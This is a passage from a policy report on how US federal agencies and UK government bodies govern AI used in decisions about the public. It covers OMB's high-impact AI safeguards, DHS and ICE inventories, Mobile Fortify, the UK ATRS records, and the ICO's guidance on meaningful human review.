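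M-25-21 also exempts pilots that are limited in scale and duration and that the Chief AI Officer approves and tracks. When possible, people must be able to opt in and out, and the agency must apply the seven practices where practicable. OMB does not specify a maximum number of people or months. M-24-10 exempted controlled tests but not ordinary real-world use. Canada applies its directive to any pilot that contributes to decisions about real clients. Pilots are a good way to find problems early, but people can lose real benefits in them.

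### Changes since April 2025

M-25-21 still seemed to be in force in late August 2026, when OPM used it as the basis for its hiring guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. The guidance does not change agencies' duty to apply the practices to high-impact hiring tools or ask their Chief AI Officer for a waiver. But OPM's reading of "principal basis" could reduce the number of hiring tools that count as high-impact.

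A month later, on 29 September, President Trump issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that tells agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?*, an article for privacy professionals, that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Agencies do not have to change documents they have already issued, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

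The order probably has no effect on the safeguards, because M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, and the order uses the existing legal definition for its new term. But the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of super intelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). If Congress replaced the existing definition of AI with a narrower one, some systems could fall outside the memorandum.

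### A fraud tool under both memoranda

Suppose an agency uses a machine learning model to look for fraud in disability claims, scoring each claim from 0 to 100. If a claim scores 80 or above, the agency holds the payment and an investigator opens a case. Denise Carter's claim scores 86 because she lives in a group home and has the same address and telephone number as 11 other claimants who live there.

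Both memoranda list fraud detection among the presumed uses. The agency's decision to hold Carter's payment rests almost entirely on the model's score. An investigator decides whether she committed fraud and may rely on other evidence. The hold itself affects her access to a benefit, so the tool is high-impact under M-25-21 and would have been rights-impacting under M-24-10, even though the model doesn't make the fraud finding.

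The agency's argument would be stronger if it kept paying claimants during investigations. Under the 2024 memorandum, the tool would still have faced the presumption, because a score used to choose whom to investigate significantly influences who gets caught. Under the 2025 memorandum, an official could write a note explaining that the score only directs investigators' attention. Carter's privacy would still be at stake if the investigator requested her bank records, so the note would need to address that too.

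For the version that holds payments, both memoranda require the agency to test the model first, but the tests might differ. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 flagged claims in a trial are fraudulent, but only 2 of the 100 flagged claims from group homes are. The model is then almost useless for people like Carter, even though the overall figure may look good enough. M-24-10 required the agency to check whether data such as a shared address could stand in for a protected characteristic, which might include a type of disability, and whether accuracy differed between demographic groups. An agency following M-25-21 could run the same checks or look only at the overall figure.

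Consultation might have revealed the problem sooner. Under M-24-10, an agency did not have to consult the people it was investigating, but it was expected to consider asking civil society groups or other experts. A disability charity would probably have mentioned group homes early on. M-25-21 requires only a way to submit feedback, where appropriate, and Carter is unlikely to use it because she does not know about the model.

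Once the agency holds the claimant's payment, the investigator is her best protection. Training should cover innocent reasons for a shared address, and the investigator should be able to release the money the same day. M-25-21 supports both measures but specifies neither. M-24-10 would also have required training on automation bias, because an investigator who sees a score of 86 may start by looking for evidence of guilt.

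If the investigator refuses the claim, Carter should have access to a human review under either memorandum, though neither gives her a right she can enforce in court. M-24-10 would also have required the agency to tell her that AI had contributed to the refusal, although the agency could have delayed the notice during an active law enforcement investigation. She could not have opted out of the model under either memorandum, because the model is used only to detect fraud.

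If the agency has no appeal process that can deal with the score and cannot build one in time, it must switch the model off and choose claims for investigation in some other way, unless its Chief AI Officer grants a waiver. The officer might argue that losing the model would seriously impede efforts to stop fraud. The published summary would then have to include a justification for using the model without an appeal, and a reader could reasonably ask why the agency did not keep paying claimants until an investigator had finished.

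## How well have US agencies complied?

Compliance was uneven when OMB's deadline for high-impact AI passed on 3 April 2026. That month the Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the safeguards for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which controls the border and enforces immigration law, posted no update until July. Almost all the evidence comes from agencies' inventories of their own systems. It shows which safeguards they claim to have, but rarely whether those safeguards catch mistakes.

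### The inventories before 2026

The early inventories were a poor basis for oversight. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 23 major civilian agencies for *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Twenty had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, about 200 of them in operation. Only five had given complete information, and the other 15 had made mistakes or left out required details, such as whether a system was in use yet. Two agencies had listed software that they later decided was not AI. GAO recommended that 15 agencies correct their inventories. The Department of Homeland Security responded with its 2023 inventory, but GAO still found gaps in it.

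In February 2024, GAO reported that DHS did not check whether the uses it listed were really AI, and that one of its two cybersecurity uses was not. DHS also left out some uses. Records released through litigation show that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of DHS that arrests and deports people, had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, according to Lawfare. The public inventory listed 23. Some of the others may have qualified for an exemption, but an audit by the DHS inspector general found 66 uses that the department had left out of its public reporting without a formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

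The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses of AI across the government, three times as many as a year earlier, according to the Federation of American Scientists. DHS (2024) reported 158 active uses and identified 39 that affected safety or rights. Agencies that could not apply the safeguards by 1 December 2024 had to ask OMB for an extension by 15 October (Biometric Update, *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*).

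In early 2025 the DHS inspector general praised the department for appointing a chief AI officer and issuing guidance, but listed 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reports the inspector general's warning that, without continuing governance, DHS's use of AI was more likely to infringe people's safety and rights. Other agencies were also unready. They had to publish new compliance plans by 30 September 2025, and progress on high-impact uses varied widely across the roughly 20 plans FedScoop (2025) found.

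### What agencies reported in April 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply and looked at their posted inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The table gives the results for the agencies with the clearest records.

| Agency | High-impact uses | Safeguards the agency reported | What else it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Completed all nine compliance fields for each use | Retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment |
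| Labor | 1 | All in place | Paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | 1 | Monitoring still in progress and no completed independent review | Removed uses that did not comply |
| State | 2 | Some in place, but no information on appeals for either use | Retired a third use, which had been a pilot |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Not all in place | Reclassified a records management system as not high-impact |
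| Energy | None deployed | None required | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses |

The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses. The General Services Administration said it had not had to stop any use for non-compliance. But its inventory does not sort uses by risk, so outsiders cannot tell which ones needed the safeguards.

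Five departments had neither posted an update nor answered FedScoop: Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, and Transportation. The public therefore could not tell whether they were running AI without safeguards. Homeland Security had the best excuse, since a partial government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, rejected that excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year. Many of the safeguards had also been in OMB's rules since March 2024.

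The inventory doesn't show whether Veterans Affairs switched off the tools behind the four uses it withdrew. It records only a change of status, and a tool labelled "pre-deployment" may still be in use, as later happened at DHS. If the department did switch the tools off until they were ready, it did exactly what OMB had asked, and the withdrawals could be the best sign that the deadline worked.

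Agencies sometimes described their compliance more favorably than their inventories showed. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, although NASA had listed two of them as unfinished.

### A completed field and a working safeguard

Veterans Affairs probably completed the same nine fields that appear in DHS entries. These fields mostly follow OMB's minimum practices, and none records whether an official checks an individual result before acting on it. The fail-safe and training fields come closest, but an agency could complete both for a system whose results nobody checks. The fields therefore cannot be used to count the high-impact uses that have real human oversight.

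Appeals have their own field, but an agency can fill it in without having an appeal process. DHS has entered "in progress" for one tool and "not applicable" for another. Veterans Affairs has 90 entries in this field but may have fewer than 90 appeal processes. Lacking one would be reasonable for some of these tools. Several help doctors review the results of colonoscopies and breast exams, and if the software misreads a scan, the patient needs another doctor to look at it quickly rather than a formal appeal.

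In February 2026 GAO found that DHS's newest inventory contained the required information, EconoTimes reports. This was an improvement on GAO's earlier findings, but it concerned the contents of the filing, not the performance of the systems. In the same inventory, DHS listed nearly every safeguard for its face-matching app as unfinished. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards for transparency, and that the public cannot use the inventory to assess the risks of particular systems. Both assessments could be right, since an inventory can include every required field and still give inadequate answers.

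The inventories would be far more useful if agencies had to report a few results. For an appeal process, agencies could start with the number of appeals in the past year and the number that succeeded. If a tool had affected 50,000 people and nobody had appealed, a reader could ask whether those people knew they could appeal.

Outsiders know even less about the Department of Defense, which does not have to list its AI uses. It told GAO that it had 378 as of February 2026. GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, recommended that the department's chief AI office define who is responsible for what in the forum that handles problems with responsible AI, and deal with its staffing needs. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations.

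### What Homeland Security changed

DHS matters most because it uses AI to decide whom to stop, search and investigate. DHS's January 2026 inventory listed 205 active AI uses, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS classed 51 as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact".

About a quarter of uses were high-impact, the same share as affected safety or rights in 2024, so OMB's looser definition caused no obvious fall. But the mix of tools had changed. ICE's total had nearly doubled in a year to 51, and ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) together accounted for more than half of the department's uses, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). One might have expected so much growth in enforcement to raise the high-impact share.

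DHS dated its next update 12 June but did not post it until July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). In the update, the department had completed most of the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had happened to these tools between April and July. The question matters because an entry completed in July does not show whether the safeguard existed by 3 April.

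Some of the changes corrected errors in the inventory. ICE had listed a translation service for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but now gave a start date of June 2025, so the tool had been in use for a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed. The Coast Guard had listed a system for spotting people in distress in the water as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024. The Coast Guard has since retired the system.

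ICE's change to its licence plate tool is harder to defend. The tool had been operational since September 2025, but ICE moved it back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in progress". ICE gave no reason. OMB exempts only limited pilots, and returning a tool to pilot status does not limit it unless the agency also reduces its area or users or sets an end date. ICE may have set such limits, but it did not publish them.

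ICE also retired two high-impact tools. The Hurricane Score, in use since February 2019, rated people from one to five on how likely they were to disappear while their immigration cases were pending. The other tool, a résumé screener, had been in use only since January 2026. Retiring these tools may have protected more people than completing any field did, but ICE did not explain its decisions, so it is unclear whether OMB's deadline was the cause. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the Hurricane Score had not helped as ICE had hoped.

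By contrast, the Transportation Security Administration raised the classification of a screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact, but then marked the appeal process as not applicable. This may be allowed, because OMB requires appeals only "when appropriate". Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or unable to travel. If he is right about its effects, an appeal is appropriate, and the agency should at least have explained why it marked the process as not applicable.

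### When is reclassification a correction?

An agency facing a close deadline has a motive to reclassify a tool, but it may also have misclassified the tool the first time.

The Department of Energy's changes look like corrections. Its two uses were Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A general assistant that drafts emails and summarises meetings is not a principal basis for a decision about anyone. But using the same assistant to compare employees before layoffs would require the safeguards. The department could strengthen its case by stating which uses it forbids. The same is probably true of the Environmental Protection Agency's records management system, as long as staff use it to file records and not to judge the people in them.

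CBP's downgrade of its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool is more suspicious. CBP gave no justification in the inventory and erased the safeguard information it had already entered. OMB requires agencies to publish a justification for each such decision, so unless CBP published one elsewhere, it did not comply. Erasing the old answers also made it impossible to tell whether CBP had finished the safeguards when it decided it did not need them.

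DHS did explain why it downgraded its use of the Consular Consolidated Database, describing the tool as an advanced search function for visa applicants' data whose results are not a principal basis for any decision. That explanation covers using the tool to find files, but officers also use it to screen applications, with facial recognition to detect fraud. If the software matches an applicant's photograph to a file under another name, that match could easily be the main reason for a refusal. DHS would need to explain what officers do after a match.

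In most of its other explanations, DHS also says that the tool supports a decision but is not a principal basis for it. DHS used much the same reasoning under President Biden. Just Security found that, in the 2024 inventory, DHS often seemed to treat a tool as not affecting rights if a human reviewed its output. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* makes a similar criticism. At least 58 project descriptions in that inventory mentioned automation, but DHS listed only one project as significantly affecting rights or safety without human intervention. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls the reliance on human review a fallacy.

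ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir, is the most disputed example. ICE officers use it to extract addresses from warrants and criminal records. DHS argues that the tool's output is only address data, which officers check before deciding what to do. This argument has some merit, because a clerk could copy the same address from the same warrant, and the warrant would still be the reason for the arrest.

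The argument is weaker if ELITE also affects where officers go. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* describes it as a tool that helps ICE choose which neighbourhoods to raid. Suppose ELITE places 30 possible targets in one district and 5 in another, and ICE therefore sends its officers to the first. Even if the officers check all 30 addresses carefully, they are not reviewing the choice of district, which affects everyone there, including people who are not on the list but may now meet an officer on their way to work.

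Reclassification is therefore most convincing when the agency can point to a fact about how staff use the tool, such as that nobody consults the output or that the agency has stopped officers from using it in decisions. When only the deadline is new, avoidance is the better explanation. DHS exempted 46 (47%) of the 97 active uses that it either classed as high-impact or had presumed to be high-impact. These decisions affect nearly half of those uses, but the figure doesn't show how many were wrong. An independent reviewer could check a sample in a few weeks.

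### The few waivers

Agencies have rarely used waivers, and most do not mention them in their inventories. In the one case FedScoop describes, the Department of Energy waived independent review for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory for lessons from past work. The department did not need the waiver, because it also classed the tool as not high-impact.

Waivers may be rare because reclassifying a tool is easier than getting a waiver, as the number of exemptions at DHS suggests. The low number would be good news if agencies were applying the safeguards instead. Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common as agencies develop their approach.

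DHS has since made its own rules easier to waive. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that the department's new AI directive took effect in September 2026 and lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including its bans on uses such as improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. Bowman pointed out that a waiver needs no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public, and no end date.

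The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so DHS can waive OMB's safeguards for high-impact AI only if it meets OMB's conditions. But the bans are DHS's own rules, and OMB's conditions may not apply to waivers of them. This could soon matter because, in the same month, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would enable it to monitor a million people. ICE said that it would assess any AI in the contract against the directive.

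### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that immigration agents use to identify people in the street. An agent photographs someone's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the image to CBP, whose software compares it with government records and returns possible matches and biographical details. The databases it searches hold about 200 million images, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*.

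The agent's own judgment is important because the databases are so large. If the software wrongly matched two different people only once in a million comparisons, a search of 200 million images would still produce about 200 false matches. The software can list the closest matches first, but if the person in the photograph is not in the databases, every match is false, and the agent has to notice that the best one is just someone who looks similar.

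ICE started using the app on 20 May 2025, almost a year before the deadline for the safeguards. In the January 2026 inventory, ICE classed the app as deployed and high-impact. DHS AI Explorer's *AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial copy of the data, lists pre-deployment testing as "in progress", although the app had been in use for eight months. It also lists the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, fail-safe and appeal process as in progress. MeriTalk reports that ICE was also still working on regular training for the agents.

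None of this broke OMB's deadline in January, but if it was still true on 3 April, ICE should have stopped using the app or obtained a waiver. DHS posted no update at the time, and when it did, the app was still deployed. EconoTimes reports that DHS had changed its answer on monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights to "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". DHS gave no monitoring results or error rate. The answers in the January entry begin with letters, which suggests that agencies choose them from a list. ICE could have changed its answer from "in progress" to "yes" after months of careful work or just by choosing a different option.

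ICE also states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching software, and refers readers to CBP's entry. This division of labour is sensible for the software itself, since CBP can measure how well it compares clear photographs. But it leaves a gap in testing, because only ICE can find out how well the software works when an agent photographs a frightened person at night, and what the agent does with a doubtful match.

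Suppose an agent stops Luis Ortega outside a supermarket, and the app returns a man with a deportation order as a possible match. Ortega has a driving licence in his own name. The January entry contains no rule on whether the agent should trust the licence or the match, although that choice decides whether Ortega goes home.

A good fail-safe would have to work on the spot. Since the app can also read fingerprints, ICE could require agents to get a fingerprint match before arresting anyone on the basis of a face match, and to call a supervisor if the person's documents conflict with the face match. It could also publish how often the fingerprint and face results conflicted. An appeal process is still necessary, for instance to correct a false record, but Ortega might have spent days in detention before he could use it.

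Outside evidence also casts doubt on the app's safeguards. DHS has told the press that "formal privacy oversight" governs Mobile Fortify, with strict limits on data access and retention. But according to Vanderbilt Law School, an internal document states that people cannot decline a scan and that DHS will store the images for 15 years, regardless of citizenship. The department's first-stage analysis concluded that the app required a privacy impact assessment, but privacy officers decided that existing documents were sufficient, according to a letter to ICE from a coalition including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025). Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* argues that the analysis would not survive serious scrutiny by Congress or a court. Assessments of older databases are unlikely to address the new risk that an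 agent can search them on the street with a photograph of a stranger.

These documents show that DHS deployed the app before finishing the safeguards, then reported progress without publishing anything that would let an outsider check it. They do not show how often the app is wrong. DHS has meanwhile planned to give the technology to local police, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026). ICE would then need to train officers it does not employ and learn from them when a match was wrong.

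## What does the UK transparency standard require, and how complete are its records?

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) requires central government bodies to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. A department must describe any human review of the tool's output, but the standard does not require human review. In November 2026 the government's website, GOV.UK, held 155 records. Outsiders cannot work out how many are missing, because the government keeps no central count of the AI tools it uses.

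### Which tools need a record?

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires all ministerial and non-ministerial departments to comply, along with arm's-length bodies that provide public services or regularly deal with the public. For example, HM Land Registry has to publish records, but the National Infrastructure Commission probably does not. The government started with 16 ministerial departments and HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, before moving on to the rest.

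The standard is only a recommendation for councils and other parts of the public sector, so the requirement leaves out many important decisions, such as who gets social housing and school places. Bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act, such as the intelligence agencies, are also exempt.

A tool has a significant influence if it "meaningfully assists, supplements, or fully automates" a decision-making process. A score or a sorting step can be enough. This test is closer to Canada's than to America's, because a tool can need a record without being a principal basis for the decision. The duty to record a tool begins at the pilot stage, and a department that stops using a tool should mark its record as retired.

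The same technology may or may not need a record, depending on its use. The table gives some of the government's examples.

| Technology | Needs a record | Probably does not |
|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | Digitising paper application forms for a service | Digitising old documents for an archive |
| Language model | Summarising the public's consultation responses for officials who will make decisions | Summarising an internal meeting |
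| Scheduling | Deciding who gets a medical appointment first | Sending internal diary invitations |
| Statistical model | Identifying people at high risk from COVID-19, to add them to a list of patients to protect | Estimating total demand for a service |
| Matching | Comparing a passport applicant's face with a photograph on file | Finding records that belong to the same person, to clean up a database |

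The last example is the least convincing. The clean-up does not itself make decisions, but if it wrongly merges two people's records, a benefits office that later relies on them could refuse the wrong person. The general test supports publishing a record for any matching tool whose results feed into decisions about individuals, and a careful department would do so.

Whether sorting tools need a record is also debatable. A tool that rates a case's complexity and assigns it to a caseworker needs one only if the department concludes that doing so could affect the decision. Canada's immigration department makes a similar judgment about its own sorting tools, and some of its exemptions are hard to understand.

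### What can departments leave out?

A department decides what to withhold by imagining a freedom of information request for the complete record. If it would release the whole record, it should publish it in full. If it would black out some details, it should remove them or describe them more generally. If it would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, it should publish nothing. The government expects this to be rare.

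Departments may worry that publishing a record would help fraudsters, harm national security or reveal a supplier's trade secrets. The government is strictest about withholding information to protect trade secrets. It warns that using the commercial exemption broadly would defeat the purpose of the policy, and says that companies selling tools for decisions about the public should be comfortable with this much openness.

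These concerns rarely justify hiding who makes the decision. A fraudster would gain a lot from learning that three claims from one address trigger an alert, but very little from learning that an officer reads the file before refusing a claim. The government accepts this distinction in its guidance for public bodies, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023). Even when technical details are too sensitive to publish, a department may be able to explain how the tool fits into the wider decision.

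The weakness is that each department applies the exemptions to its own tools and need not publish how many it has left out altogether. The US rules of 2024 required agencies to give such totals for AI uses they did not list individually. A British department could do the same without identifying any tool, and readers would then know how many records it had withheld.

### What does a record reveal about who decides?

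Each record has two tiers. Tier 1 describes the tool in a few sentences for the general public. Tier 2 is for journalists, campaigners and other specialists, and covers the people responsible for the tool, the reasons for using it, its place in the decision, and its technical design, data and risks. The questions about human review are in Tier 2. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a study for the government, ranked human oversight sixth in importance among ten categories of Tier 2 information, behind the tool's description and purpose, contact details, data privacy and data sets.

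The government's guidance includes a fictional record of a council's algorithm for allocating secondary school places. The government offers it as a model for departments, so it is a good guide to how much readers can learn from a well-completed record, though real records may be better or worse. The table covers the record's six fields on the decision process.

| Field | What the council reports | What a parent still could not learn |
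|---|---|---|
| Process integration | The tool recommends an allocation, and the admissions team reviews it manually before telling families | Whether the team considers each child or only the overall list |
| Provided information | Officers see the recommendation, the factors behind it and a map of applicants' homes | Whether families get the same explanation |
| Human decisions and review | Officers "sense check" the allocations and can override them, schools can review theirs, and a director approves the result | How many officers do this, how long they have and how often they change a place |
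| Frequency and scale | About 3,000 decisions a year | How many were close calls |
| Required training | Officers learn to use the tool and to troubleshoot | Whether they learn when the tool is likely to be wrong |
| Appeals and review | Families have two weeks to appeal to a human officer, and are likely to succeed only if the council misapplied its criteria | How many appeals succeed |

A parent reading this record would learn that officers can change the result, which team to contact and how long she has to appeal. She would also learn that the tool uses a company's neural network to estimate travel times, so if her daughter missed a place because of distance, she could ask the council to check the estimate.

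But she would struggle to find out who really decides. According to Tier 1, the tool "assigns each child to a school", with no mention of officers. In Tier 2, the tool is described as making a recommendation in one field and about 3,000 decisions in another. The difference matters because a director who approves a list of 3,000 names has not considered each child individually. The council collects figures on overrides and successful appeals but leaves them out of its record.

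At two minutes per child, an officer could check all 3,000 allocations in 100 hours, or less than three working weeks. The council expects the tool to save 20 weeks of staff time, so it would still save more than 17 weeks with this check. A real council in this position should state in its record whether an officer looks at every allocation.

Departments could make their records much more useful by adding the number of officers who review the output, the average time they spend on a case and the share of results they change. Collecting these figures would take some work, but the government estimates that writing the record takes three to five hours once a team has the information.

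The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) introduced version 4 of the template, which has clearer prompts and separate questions about the data used to develop a model and the data used in operation. Some fields may therefore have been reworded, but the announcement does not mention any new duty to review decisions.

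The government also did not point to such a duty when asked in Parliament what level of human oversight applies to AI-assisted decisions. In *Government Departments*, Murray (2026), a minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, referred to guidance such as the government's AI Playbook but did not specify a level.

### When does the law require a human?

The duty to involve a human comes from data protection law, which applies whether or not a tool has an ATRS record. The main rules are in the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR). Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

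The new articles require safeguards after software makes a significant decision, including a human review if the person affected asks for one. They do not generally require a human to take part beforehand.

The older, stricter rules still apply to special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity and religion, and biometric data used to identify someone. A department can base a solely automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent, or if a contract or the law provides a basis and the decision also meets a condition of substantial public interest. Disability benefit claims depend on health data, so a department could let software alone decide them only if it satisfied one of these conditions. Otherwise, an officer would have to take a meaningful part in each decision.

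Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, argues that the Act weakens the incentive to involve people. Under the old law, an organisation could avoid a general ban on solely automated decisions by putting a human in the process. Most of those decisions are now lawful, so it can leave the human out and offer a review later. Critics worry instead that the Act rewards token involvement. Both effects are plausible, because a department that expects few complaints may drop the officer, while one that expects many may keep an officer who simply approves every decision.

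People also have a general right to object when a public authority uses their personal data for a public task. The Act did not change this right. If someone objects, the authority must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Shoosmiths argues that a human must consider those reasons, though this person may review the general practice rather than the individual's case.

### What counts as meaningful involvement?

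The ICO, the data protection regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. In ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator expects a person who takes a meaningful part in a decision to:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- consider the relevant data behind the decision.

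A person must review the decision before the organisation applies it to anyone, and should meet these criteria in every case, so spot checks are not enough. If officials check one benefit refusal in fifty, the other 49 are solely automated and the safeguards apply to them. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as meaningful involvement. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part.

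On this reading, an officer who approves sixty recommendations in a morning without opening the files has not been meaningfully involved, and the law treats the decisions as made by software alone. This addresses automation bias better than anything in the ATRS, because a department cannot avoid the safeguards just by having an officer sign off. But the person affected has to find out that the review was a formality, and the department is unlikely to tell them.

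Under this test, the fictional council's officers have not considered each child if they only check that the overall allocation makes sense. The ICO also tells organisations to consider access to education when they judge how serious a decision's effects are. The council might therefore be making 3,000 solely automated decisions while describing them as recommendations. It could comply by having officers consider each child properly, or by accepting that the decisions are automated and giving every family the safeguards.

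Those safeguards require more than the council commits to in its record. ICO guidance requires an explanation of the individual decision, not just a general account of the system. For a loan, this might include the data used, the period they cover and the risk factors the system found. An organisation must respond to a challenge within a month, or within three if the case is complex. It should also monitor how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may mean the system is faulty. The ICO does not require organisations to publish these figures, but they would fit well in an ATRS record.

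The ICO's definition of a decision may leave a gap. It excludes systems that merely apply a rule a human has already set, such as one that accepts some payment cards and rejects others. A department could try to claim this exception for a scheme like Robodebt, which divided yearly income by 26. The better view is that such a scheme does make decisions, because it analyses a person's earnings to determine whether they owe money. A public sector example of this kind would make the final guidance clearer.

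The guidance on AI and automated decisions was still forthcoming on 13 November 2026, according to the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May (ICO, 2026), and the ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in development, gives winter 2026 for the final version. Until then, organisations have a version that predates the new law and a draft that the ICO may change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says that the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, and that separate, similar provisions apply to law enforcement and the intelligence services.

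Clearer rules would help. The ICO (2026) acknowledges in its draft impact assessment that there is evidence of organisations applying meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### How many records has the government published?

Public bodies published very few records under the standard while it was voluntary. On 8 May 2025 the Government Digital Service counted 59 records, 53 of which it had added in the previous 12 months. So only about six were on the website in May 2024, two and a half years after the government launched the standard.

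The number of published records rose quickly after the standard became mandatory. Think Digital Partners' *Lifting the veil* (2025) reported 55 records in April 2025, and the Government Digital Service puts the figure for May at over 70. *Designing transparency for government AI* counted 125 in about April 2026. The government's search index, *Document type*, showed 155 pages in both June and November 2026, so either publication had stalled or nobody had updated the figure.

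The requirement clearly made a difference, but it needed staff to make it work. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who was responsible for getting departments to adopt the standard, explains in the Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* that teams do not send in records just because someone agreed to in a meeting. Her team went through departments in phases, working with their chief data officers to find the tools.

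However, the total number of records is a poor measure of openness about decisions, because it includes some from bodies that do not have to publish any. Of 36 records that the Government Digital Service described as recent in May 2025, 10 came from councils and devolved administrations. Records of retired tools can also stay on the list.

Some of the tools also have little to do with decisions about individuals. The Met Office published a record for the supercomputer that produces its weather forecasts, and the Foreign Office published one for a tool that suggests guidance to British people abroad. The Warm Home Discount tool is more relevant because it lets the energy department issue rebates on energy bills automatically, without an application. Someone whom the tool wrongly leaves out may not realise that there was a decision to challenge.

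Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* collected 136 records from 73 public bodies, an average of fewer than two each. The science department and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had the most, with six each. The official index lists more than 136 records, so the research group probably missed some or collected its data earlier.

Six records seems low for DWP, which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people. The Home Office and HM Revenue and Customs, which also make very large numbers of decisions, had no more than five each. These departments may use fewer tools than expected, combine several models in one record or rely on the exemptions. They may also have overlooked some tools that they should have recorded. The counts do not show which of these explanations apply.

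### Have departments recorded all their tools?

The Government Digital Service says that by the end of 2025 it had published records for all in-scope tools that departments had identified as of March 2025. It says this gives "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. *Designing transparency for government AI* also reports that the government met its commitment to publish these records.

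The first statement may well be true, but it is much narrower than it sounds. It excludes arm's-length bodies, many of which run frontline services. It also excludes tools that departments identified after March 2025, so a department could have launched a tool that April and still had no record for it at the end of the year. Most importantly, it covers only the tools that departments found in their own searches. If a department overlooked a scoring model in a regional office, the government could keep its promise without ever recording that model.

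The statement is also impossible to check without the March 2025 list, which would show how many tools the government promised to record. The total number of records on GOV.UK is not enough, because it includes councils as well as departments and old tools as well as new ones. The government could publish a short table showing how many tools each department identified, recorded and exempted.

The claim about a full picture is harder to accept. When asked on 13 February 2026 whether the science department kept a register of AI systems across government, Murray pointed to the ATRS. Eleven days later, asked how many AI tools central government was using, he wrote that departments were deploying a growing number but that no single reporting system counted them all. Many of these tools may be outside the standard's scope, as meeting summaries and internal chatbots are, but without a full count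 nobody can check whether departments are applying that scope correctly.

Readers can filter the GOV.UK search page for transparency records by organisation. According to the data behind the page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, the filter lists 16 of the 17 organisations in the first phase, omitting the Department for Culture, Media and Sport. The department may still have published records, because the filter also omits the Money and Pensions Service, which had five records in Tesseract's collection. A reader who relies on the filter could therefore wrongly conclude that a body has no records.

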